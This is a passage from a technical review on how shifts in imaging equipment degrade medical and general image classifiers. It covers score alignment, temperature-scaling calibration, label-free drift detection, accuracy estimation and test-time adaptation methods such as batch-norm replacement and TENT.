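| IMS Giotto mammograms | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens mammograms | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE mammograms | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| CAMELYON17, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| CAMELYON17, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Only the IMS Giotto result improved substantially by this measure. In the other four cases, either sensitivity or specificity had risen and the other had fallen by about as much. UPA brought them back into balance but hardly changed their sum. That is still useful to a screening programme, which deliberately chooses its balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

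UPA also brought calibration back to about its original level. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13 on the source machine, 0.29 on a new machine before alignment and 0.14 after it. An error of 0.13 is already large, and UPA does not correct it. A likely reason for this error is that 22.7% of the training images showed cancer, compared with 2.5% of the images from the source machine.

About 250 women's scores from the new machine were enough for good results on the mammograms, and many screening sites see 500 women within days. The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from a certain week onwards. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed at once, and UPA soon restored it. The researchers refitted the alignment every week on the scores from the previous two weeks, so in the first week after an update it relies only on scores from the old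 software and cannot yet correct for the change.

### When the prevalence changes too

UPA has no way of telling whether scores have risen because the machine changed or because more of the women are ill. It makes the share of scores above the threshold the same as before in either case. If a share $\pi$ of the women have cancer, the recall rate is

$$r = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

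In a screening programme where 2% of women have cancer, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would recall 11.6% of them. If a clinic for women with symptoms, where 20% of patients have cancer, started using the same system and the same model of machine, the system should recall 26%, but UPA would lower the rate to 11.6%. Even if every recalled woman had cancer, the system would catch only 11.6 of every 20 cancers, a sensitivity of 58%, compared with 90% without UPA.

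Small changes in the share of women with cancer matter much less in screening, where most recalls are false alarms. If that share rose from 2% to 3%, the correct overall recall rate would rise only from 11.6% to 12.4%. Other changes in the patients can also make the method give wrong results, for example if a clinic begins to see more women with dense breasts and the model gives them higher scores.

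If the new prevalence is known, one can resample the stored scores to match it before aligning. If nobody knows why the scores have moved, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against correcting them automatically and suggest waiting a few days to look for other causes. Their main tests favoured UPA because prevalence was similar within each dataset, with cancer present in 1.8% to 2.5% of the mammograms from each machine and in half of the tissue images from each hospital. The AUC also held up on all the new equipment. Where it falls, as it did for some of the MRI classifiers in the previous section, UPA cannot restore it.

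### Why a temperature fitted on old images may not suit new ones

A decision threshold requires accurate scores at only one point, whereas calibration concerns every level of confidence. For years, researchers mostly tested calibration methods on images from the same source as the calibration images. Ovadia and colleagues changed this in 2019 by showing, according to the summary in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), that calibration gets worse under dataset shift even where classifiers keep some of their accuracy.

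Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to calibrate a trained classifier. It divides all the class scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{s_j/T}}$$

With class scores of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 67% at $T=1$, 51% at $T=2$ and 87% at $T=0.5$. Dividing every score by $T$ keeps the highest score highest, so predictions and accuracy do not change. To find $T$, one takes labelled images that the classifier did not train on and picks the value that gives their correct labels the highest probability overall.

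Those images normally come from the source equipment, so the fitted temperature may not suit a new camera. Imagine a classifier with two classes that always scores its chosen class 4 points above the other, which gives a confidence of 98%. If it is right on 88% of the source images, the best temperature is about 2, because $1/(1+e^{-4/2}) = 0.88$. Suppose a new camera reduces the accuracy to 70% but leaves the 4-point gap unchanged. The confidence stays at 88%, which is 18 percentage points too high. The right temperature would be about 4.7, but finding it requires labels for the new images. Real classifiers tend to become less confident on unfamiliar images, but often by less than their accuracy falls.

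*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies this argument to methods that try to improve calibration by using unlabelled target images. Some of the models being calibrated have already been adapted to the target, which can itself cause overconfidence. Some of these methods train a second classifier to tell source from target images, then give more weight to the source images that look most like the target ones. They still calibrate only on source images, so their estimate of accuracy remains too optimistic. This hides overconfidence and leads to a poor choice of temperature.

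A temperature also cannot undo a constant offset. Suppose the new scanner adds the same amount $d$ to the difference between the two class scores of every image. An image that used to get 50% for each class now gets $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$ for one of them, and no value of $T$ brings that back to 50%. The formula would also have to subtract $d$. UPA can correct such an offset if prevalence is stable.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested temperature scaling on real chest X-rays, fitting the temperature on one large collection, CheXpert, and applying it to another, MIMIC-CXR. The ECE improved slightly at best, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which raised confidence in every prediction, including the wrong ones. This brings confidence closer to accuracy only if the model is underconfident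 and mostly right. The two collections differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so the result applies more to moving a model to another hospital than to replacing a scanner.

The Brier score responds to this kind of harm more directly than the ECE. As a formula, for $N$ images and $C$ classes, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $i$ and $y_{ik}$ is the truth (1 or 0). A lower score is better. In the two-class example, a correct prediction with 88% confidence adds $2 \times 0.12^2 = 0.03$ to the sum, and a wrong one adds $2 \times 0.88^2 = 1.55$.

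| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera, $T = 2$ | 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.21 |
| New camera, $T = 2$ | 70% | 88% | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| New camera, $T = 4.7$ | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.42 |

The right temperature brings the expected calibration error (ECE) back to zero, although the classifier still makes far more mistakes than it did with the old camera. The Brier score improves only from 0.48 to 0.42, because it also reflects the loss of accuracy. Reporting both scores shows whether a method has improved the probabilities or the predictions.

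### Calibrating for a shift in advance

A 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues is the broadest comparison of calibration methods under realistic shifts, covering eight tasks and 420 models. Two of the tasks are close to a change of equipment. In the first, models learn to grade breast density in four classes from one kind of Selenia Dimensions image, and are tested on another kind from the Selenia Dimensions and on images from five other machines. The second uses CAMELYON17, with three hospitals for training and two for testing. Roschewitz and colleagues treat this as a change of stain, although the scanners and patients also differ.

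Adding unrelated pictures to the calibration images was the most effective measure for single models. The researchers added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images, labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class, and fitted the temperature on the combined set. Calibration on the shifted images improved in all eight tasks, even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with these extra pictures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for dataset shift.

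The two-class example suggests why this works. If the classifier is as confident about textures as about ordinary images, the best confidence for the combined set is the average of the two targets, weighted by their numbers:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.50}{1.1} \approx 0.845$$

The temperature rises from 2 to about 2.35. On the new camera, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 18 points to 14.5. On the old camera, where there was no gap, the classifier becomes 3.5 points underconfident. The textures make the classifier less confident without adding any information about the new camera, which helps if the change lowers the classifier's accuracy.

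In the study, better calibration on shifted images came with worse calibration on source images for five of the eight tasks, including the tissue slides but not the mammograms. A hospital has the worse calibration for as long as it keeps its old scanner and benefits only after a change, so the extra pictures make most sense where a change is likely and labels will be slow to arrive.

Another method gives each image its own temperature, depending on how far its features lie from those of known images. It helped considerably on the mammograms, but it made some calibration methods worse on the tissue slides. A hospital could not have predicted the tissue slide result from the mammography result, so a method that works for one kind of equipment change needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it for another.

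During training, label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. Models trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when they weren't adjusted after training. With a good adjustment, the choice of training method made no consistent difference. Starting from a foundation model improved calibration regardless of the calibration method used afterwards. This benefit came from the foundation model's earlier training and not from its size, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated.

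The advice is different for ensembles, which average the probabilities of several models. In the study's ensembles of three models, the texture pictures often made calibration worse on both source images and shifted ones, including the mammograms and tissue slides. Averaging already lowers confidence when models disagree. If two models give a class 90% and the third gives it 10%, the average is 63%. Making each model less confident before averaging may therefore leave the ensemble underconfident.

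For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting an ordinary temperature for each model on source images alone, then averaging the models' predictions. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave better calibration on source images but worse on shifted ones. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each model calibrated separately, but these ensembles require running several large models on every image.

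## Detecting a measurement shift without labels

An operator has to notice an equipment change before correcting for it, and the correct labels may arrive too late to help. A biopsy result, for example, can take weeks. Until then, the operator can check equipment records, simple image statistics such as average brightness, the network's internal features, and its output scores.

### Equipment records

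The easiest evidence to collect is metadata, the information stored with an image about the machine and its settings. In the Scottish study, the metadata included the software version, so an automatic alert for new versions would have flagged each upgrade on the day it happened.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes such alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 image-analysis programs of its own. Staff get an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside the range seen so far. One program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing in 2024. The records first pointed to a new type of CT scanner, and then to the large images and thin slices it often produced. The team stopped sending such images to the program while it developed a new model.

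Those failures were easy to notice because the program produced no output. A classifier would usually return an answer for the unfamiliar images, right or wrong. Metadata also doesn't include changes that nobody records, such as a new lamp or a fresh batch of tissue stain. A new version number doesn't show whether predictions have got worse.

### Why image statistics can be ambiguous

Take again the camera that reads 100 for class A and 150 for class B. If the two classes are equally common, the average reading is 125. One week the average rises to 140, which has at least two possible explanations:

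| Explanation | Readings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Class B now makes up 80% of items | 20% at 100, 80% at 150 | 140 |
| The camera reads 15 higher | 50% at 115, 50% at 165 | 140 |

In this example, the full distribution of readings shows which change occurred. A change in class proportions leaves the readings at 100 and 150 and alters only their shares, while a camera change moves the readings themselves. A classifier with its threshold at 125 still gets every item right in both cases, so the alarm would be detecting a real change that causes no errors.

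The two explanations are harder to tell apart when readings vary within each class. If the standard deviation within each class is 50, the distributions under the two explanations overlap, with overall standard deviations of about 54 and 56. Telling them apart by their spread would take roughly 1,500 images.

In some cases, no number of unlabeled images is enough to distinguish a measurement shift from a change in class proportions. Suppose two classes are equally common, with class A readings spread evenly from 0 to 100, class B readings spread evenly from 100 to 200, and the threshold at 100. If class B rises to 80% of items, a fifth of the readings lie below 100 and four fifths above. A software update could produce exactly the same distribution without any change in the classes, by stretching the range 0–40 to 0–100 and squeezing 40–200 into 100–200. The classifier makes no mistakes when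 only the class proportions change, but after the software update it gets 30% of all items wrong, because class A items that used to read between 40 and 100 now read above 100.

If each image is reduced to a single continuous brightness reading, any change in the histogram caused by a shift in class proportions could also be caused by some change in the camera's brightness curve. The histogram is therefore enough to tell the two apart only if we know what kinds of camera change are plausible, such as a constant offset. Other properties of the images can also help. For example, a new sensor might make pictures of class A grainier, but a rise in the share of class B would not.

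### Identifying the type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues' 2024 method uses this extra information to separate a change in prevalence from a change in the images. It needs a reference set of up to 2,000 images that represent the model's validation conditions, and a batch of recent unlabelled images. It runs two kinds of test, both of which *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) had examined as ways to detect dataset shift.

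The output test compares the classifier's probabilities for each class in the two sets. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_s \bigl|F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s)\bigr|$$

The feature test uses a second network, which learned general image features without labels. This matters because a pneumonia classifier may ignore traces of the scanner that a general network picks up. The test measures the similarity $\kappa$ between pairs of images, which is close to 1 for nearly identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. It then compares the average similarity within each set with the average between the sets:

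$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar\kappa_{\text{old,old}} + \bar\kappa_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar\kappa_{\text{old,new}}$$

This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is near zero if the two sets come from the same distribution. To check whether a value is unusually large, the test compares it with the values obtained by repeatedly shuffling the images between the sets.

The method combines the tests as follows:

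1. Run the output test for each class and the feature test once. With two classes that makes three tests, so each must pass a stricter cut-off than usual to keep false alarms at about 5% overall. If none does, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set to match those proportions.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, report a prevalence shift.
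5. If it remains, the images have changed. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift, and otherwise a change in the images alone.

Step 2 looks for a weight $w_i$ for each class, the ratio of its new share to its old one, that satisfies

$$P_{\text{old}}(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}$$

where the outer sum runs over the $m$ new images. In the brightness example, if the classifier is certain of every answer and calls 20% of the new items A, the equation for class A becomes $0.5 = 0.2/w_A$. The weight is 0.4, and the new share of class A is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$.

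Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms from six scanners, and retina photographs from three public collections. They created each shift by choosing which images went into the test set, for example by raising the share from one scanner, and repeated every test 200 times. The two kinds of test turned out to have different blind spots. In their published reply to reviewers, they give these detection rates for 1,000 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection:

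| Test | Change in prevalence | Change in the share of women | Change in the mix of scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Features | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The two tests together detected nearly all of these shifts. On mammograms from 250 women, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while feature tests with a trained network detected at least 80%. A service that monitors only its recall rate may therefore miss many equipment changes, although these may be the ones that affect decisions least.

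With 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, the full method correctly identified scanner changes 89% of the time on average. It identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. Combined changes of scanner and prevalence were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the method identified them in 77% of cases on PadChest and 79% on the mammograms. It reached 100% on the retina photographs, but those collections come from different countries as well as different cameras, so the differences were probably easier to detect.

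The main limitation for equipment monitoring is that the method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. A change in the share of women among the patients gives the same result as a change of scanner, so the operator still needs metadata to find the cause. One of the reviewers also pointed out that nobody had tested whether acting on the result improves a model's performance.

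The decision rule can also give the wrong result when the classifier fails. If the camera reads 50 higher and the classifier therefore confidently labels every image B, steps 2 and 3 reduce the reference set to class B. The outputs now match, but the features still differ because half of the new readings are 200. The method therefore reports a mixed shift, although the class proportions never changed.

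### Alarms and actual harm

A detectable change may have no effect on the predictions. Let $z$ be the features, and $W$ and $k$ the weights and constants of the classifier head. If the features change by some $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(z+\delta) + k = Wz + k$$

and every score stays the same. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made six changes of this kind to the features of two chest X-ray networks. A feature test raised the alarm all six times and an output test never did. Across 30 digital alterations of the images, such as blur and lower contrast, the feature test raised the alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

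However, feature tests can miss shifts that output tests detect. In two other networks, the researchers shifted the scores by changing the features as little as possible. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, while the feature test detected none of the six shifts.

The best signal for predicting harm depends on the kind of harm. The change in average predicted probability was a good guide to how much the Brier score would worsen, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the other alterations. It predicted the loss of AUC less accurately than a guess made the same way. The first two networks were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the other two were somewhat better, and their features could also change without affecting the scores.

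Badea and colleagues cite *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which covers 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged, as evidence that drift signals and overall performance do not always change together outside the laboratory either. A feature alarm is a good reason to check the equipment, but does not by itself justify switching off a classifier.

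### Flagging individual images

The tests described so far compare batches of images. An out-of-distribution detector instead scores each image by how closely it resembles the training data, so a system can reject unfamiliar images one by one. Researchers usually test these detectors on objects from outside the training classes. After a camera change, however, the objects still belong to the training classes, and the operator wants to know whether the classifier will mislabel the image.

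Baek and colleagues tested five detectors for this purpose on ImageNet-ES, using the small network EfficientNet-B0. The oldest, MSP, is the classifier's confidence, and ODIN refines it. Average scores from both rose fairly steadily with accuracy across the 54 combinations of lighting and manual camera settings. The link was weaker for the three newer detectors, ReAct, ASH and ViM. ViM classified many images as familiar even under settings where accuracy was close to zero.

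Baek and colleagues also measured how well each detector separated correct from incorrect predictions, using a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ViM and ASH, although ViM did best on five collections of unfamiliar objects. Detectors had apparently become better at recognising new kinds of object but worse at recognising bad photographs of known ones. This evidence comes from one camera photographing a screen, but it suggests that operators should try plain confidence (MSP) before a more elaborate detector.

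### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a classifier is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate how often it is right:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the confidence for image $i$ and $M$ is the number of new images. Most networks are overconfident, so the confidence first needs adjusting on labelled source images. One option is a temperature that makes average confidence equal to source accuracy. Another, average thresholded confidence, looks for a cut-off that the right share of images exceeds. If accuracy on the source images is 88% and 88% of them have a confidence above 0.70, the cut-off is 0.70. If only 75% of the new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

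Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit a separate confidence adjustment for each predicted class. Networks trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones, and a single adjustment cannot correct both. Their tool, MOVAL, also averages several estimates. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points. The first two rows use networks trained on versions of the CIFAR training sets in which some classes were rare.

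| Test images | Raw confidence | One temperature | One cut-off | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with 95 corruptions | 32.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 with 95 corruptions | 46.7 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions from seven other collections | 20.8 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

These are good results, especially for the skin lesions, where the shift is real. But the researchers chose different combinations of estimates for different tasks, so a user with a new task may get worse results. The errors were also much larger for other measures. The ensemble's estimate of sensitivity was off by an average of 15.8 points across the three tasks, which is too much for a screening service that needs to know how many cancers it misses.

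All of these estimates assume that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way after the shift as before it. With the camera that reads 50 higher, the classifier stays fully confident, so its estimated accuracy is close to 100% while its true accuracy is 50%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, reports an expected calibration error of 0.40 under simulated cloud for a model whose temperature was fitted on clear images. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence would have been 40 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

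Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every kind of shift. They found that the source adjustment was still useful when the scanner or site changed, but they recommend labelling a small sample if the estimated accuracy falls below the acceptable level or if the estimates vary widely between confidence scores. In the brightness example, the classifier is wrong and fully confident, so neither warning sign would necessarily appear.

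### Labelled samples and fixed test objects

Estimating accuracy from a labelled sample requires no such assumption. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen images is off by about 3 points on average, slightly less than the MOVAL ensemble's error on the skin lesions. This sampling error does not depend on how the camera has changed the images. But labels take time to collect, and Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, consider labelled checks better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring.

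When a disease is rare, a random sample must be large to include enough cases. If 1% of women have cancer, a sample needs about 10,000 women to include 100 cancers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests sampling separately from important patient groups, which gives better estimates of prevalence from the same number of labels. For systems that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection. If one in 200 of the "normal" X-rays showed disease, 600 re-readings would find about three such X-rays. The radiologists would be reading images from the changed equipment, so they might miss anything it no longer shows.

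If a fixed test object that always read 100 now reads 115, the camera or its lighting has changed, regardless of any change in the mix of items on the production line. The statistical tests above cannot establish this as directly. Photographing the object several times is enough to allow for ordinary noise. US rules already require a comparable routine in mammography, with regular reviews of equipment and image quality. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* discusses this routine as a possible model for monitoring AI.

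Measuring accuracy takes a labelled collection, because a single object reveals little about it. A factory can keep a few hundred sorted items and photograph them again after every change of camera, lamp or software, much as Baek and colleagues rephotographed the same pictures under different settings. A pathology laboratory can rescan stored slides with confirmed diagnoses, although this tests a change of scanner and not a change of stain. Radiology departments cannot rescan the same patients after every change, and an artificial test object does not reproduce the variety of real tissue, so they depend more on metadata alerts and on diagnoses that arrive later.

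## Adapting with normalisation statistics and entropy minimisation

An operator who knows that the equipment has changed may need to adjust the classifier, usually without labels and often without the original training images. The simplest adjustment replaces some stored averages inside the network and involves no training. Other methods train the network on its own predictions. This can raise accuracy more, but it tends to make the network overconfident, and over a long deployment it can make the network perform worse than it would have with no adjustment.

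### Replacing the stored averages

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Such a layer takes the response $x$ of one filter and computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\hat{x} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that filter's responses, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch, the small group of images that the network processes together. After training, the layer uses fixed values collected from the training images, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on its neighbours in the batch. Those fixed values describe the source equipment.

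*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposes adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), which recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on unlabelled target images and leaves all learned parameters unchanged, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The idea is that the weights hold information about the classes, while the normalisation statistics reflect the kind of image. In a preliminary test, a simple classifier given the statistics of 64 images could identify almost perfectly which of two photo collections they came from.

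In the example of the camera that reads 100 for class A and 150 for class B, the classes are equally common, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. The classifier predicts B whenever the normalised reading is above zero.

| | Readings (A, B) | Mean used | Standard deviation used | Normalised (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 100, 150 | 125 | 25 | −1, +1 |
| New camera adds 50, old statistics | 150, 200 | 125 | 25 | +1, +3 |
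| New camera adds 50, new statistics | 150, 200 | 175 | 25 | −1, +1 |
| New camera halves all readings, new statistics | 50, 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 | −1, +1 |

With the old statistics, the classifier calls everything B. With new ones, it receives the same values as before the change. This works for any change of the form $x' = ax + b$ with $a > 0$, because the mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$:

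$$\frac{x' - (a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Ioffe and Szegedy put the normalisation layer immediately before the step that replaces negative values with zero. In the earlier edge-filter example, halving the contrast pushed the outline of an object below the threshold. With new statistics, a normalisation layer in this position doubles the differences again before the threshold applies. But it cannot undo sensor saturation or a tone curve that brightens dark areas more than light ones.

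The gains are large for networks trained on ImageNet alone. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that this method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, and that every family of network improved among the 25 networks tested. There is also some evidence from real sensors. Li and colleagues trained a network to outline clouds in pictures from one satellite and applied it to pictures from two others. The same replacement raised the overlap between the predicted and true cloud areas from 39.0% to 64.5% on one and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy on the CAMELYON17 tissue slides.

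Replacing the normalisation statistics helps much less with models trained on very large collections. A network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures had a mean corruption error of 51.7% without new statistics and 51.6% with them, and a larger version got slightly worse with them. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, have no batch normalisation. They normalise each image by its own statistics, so there are no stored values to replace.

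### Small batches and unequal classes

The quality of the new statistics depends on the images used to compute them. If the batch in the example contains only one item, the mean equals that item's reading, so the normalised value is zero for every class. Real networks lose less information because they also average over all positions in the image, so a single image supplies many values.

Schneider and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing old and new statistics:

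$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{source}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{target}}$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of target images and $N$ sets how much the old values count. With $N = 16$ and eight images from the camera that adds 50, the mean moves from 125 to about 142, a third of the way to the right value. On ImageNet-C, a single image with $N = 16$ was enough to lower ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%. Without the old values, it took about eight images to do better than no adaptation, and the benefit levelled off at 62.2% after 16 to 32. On CIFAR-10-C, whose pictures are much smaller, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) found that going beyond about 100 images brought only marginal improvements.

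A change in the class mix is harder to deal with, because more images do not help. If the old camera is still in use but class B now makes up 80% of items, the mean rises to 140 and the standard deviation falls to 20. An item that reads 135, which used to be normalised to +0.4 and classified as B, is now normalised to −0.25 and classified as A. In a batch made up entirely of class B, roughly half the items would fall below the mean and be classified as A. The method treats every change in the averages as a change of equipment, although it is impossible to tell from the averages alone whether the equipment or the class mix has changed.

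### Training a network on its own predictions

Pseudo-labelling takes the network's class predictions for the target images, keeps those whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and trains the network on them as if they were correct labels.

TENT, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, needs no threshold. It minimises the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

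$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_{ik}\log p_{ik}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $i$. A 60–40 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. For each batch, TENT does the following:

1. Replace the normalisation statistics in every layer with those of the batch.
2. Predict the classes and compute the entropy.
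3. Change each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

All other weights stay fixed. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, so the method needs little computation and the network can't drift as far from what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues justify using entropy by showing that confident predictions are more often correct and that stronger corruption raises entropy.

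Their results on the CIFAR sets at the highest severity separate the contribution of the new statistics from that of the training:

| Error rate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| TENT | 14.3% | 37.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, TENT reduced error by 26.5 percentage points, but updating the normalisation statistics alone reduced it by 23.5. Training on the network's own predictions added the other 3 points, and it can also do harm. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers from street photographs, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

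SHOT, another widely used method, changes more of the network. According to *Learning with Calibration* (2025), it freezes the classifier head and updates the feature extractor, using pseudo-labels and information maximisation. The second of these adds a term to the entropy loss that rewards variety across the batch:

$$L_{\text{IM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) - H(\bar{p}), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

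where $H$ is the entropy. If the network calls every image B with full confidence, both terms are zero. If it confidently calls half of them A and half B, the loss is −0.69, which is lower and therefore better. This discourages the network from giving every image the same answer. But it also assumes that the classes are about equally common. If 80% of the items really are B, fully confident and correct predictions give a loss of −0.50, so the network can lower its loss by mislabelling some B items as A.

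Eastwood and colleagues point out that the target images' features must also form fairly well separated groups before adaptation, with most images in each group belonging to the same class. If the new camera has mixed the groups together, making predictions more confident only reinforces the existing mistakes.

### The cost in calibration

Entropy falls whenever confidence rises, whether or not the prediction is correct. Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a confidence of 60% and is right 70% of the time. It is slightly underconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10. If adaptation raises every confidence to 99% without changing any predictions, the ECE becomes $|0.70 - 0.99| = 0.29$ and the Brier score worsens from 0.44 to 0.59. Raising confidence only to 70% would have made the calibration perfect, but the entropy loss keeps falling as confidence rises past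 that point.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) isolates this effect in models that match pictures with text by examining only images whose top prediction stays the same during adaptation. For ordinary classifiers, *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that TENT tripled the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise. The error rose steadily with further updates, even though the noise did not change. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that TENT increasingly raised confidence in uncertain predictions.

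Entropy minimisation can worsen calibration even when it improves accuracy. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), the expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise as adapted networks became more accurate than the original. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization* found that updating the normalisation statistics without entropy training improved calibration on corrupted images. If users act on a system's confidence scores, this is a good reason to try updating the statistics first and to stop there if accuracy is acceptable.

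### How errors build up

All images in a batch share the same scales and shifts, so an update that makes one prediction more confident also changes the others. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is a shift $\beta$, which adds the same amount to every score. A positive score means class B, and a negative score means class A. After a camera change, an A image scores −0.5 and a B image scores +1.5. Both predictions are correct, but the B score is three times as far from zero.

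| $\beta$ | Score of A item | Score of B item | Average entropy | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.57 | both |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.52 | B only |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.16 | B only |

Each increase in $\beta$ lowers the total entropy, so training keeps raising $\beta$. At first this increases the A item's entropy, because its negative score moves towards zero. But the B item's entropy falls by more, and once the A item's score has crossed zero, both entropies fall. The network ends up classifying everything as B with high confidence. The loss improves throughout, so monitoring the loss alone would not reveal the problem.

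Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in practice in *RDumb*. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), blends pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, slowly fading one out as the next fades in. Each run lasts 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the previous standard test, and they chose the mixture so that an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy stays about the same throughout. A network has "collapsed" if its accuracy drops below that of the unadapted network.

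| Average accuracy on CCC | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

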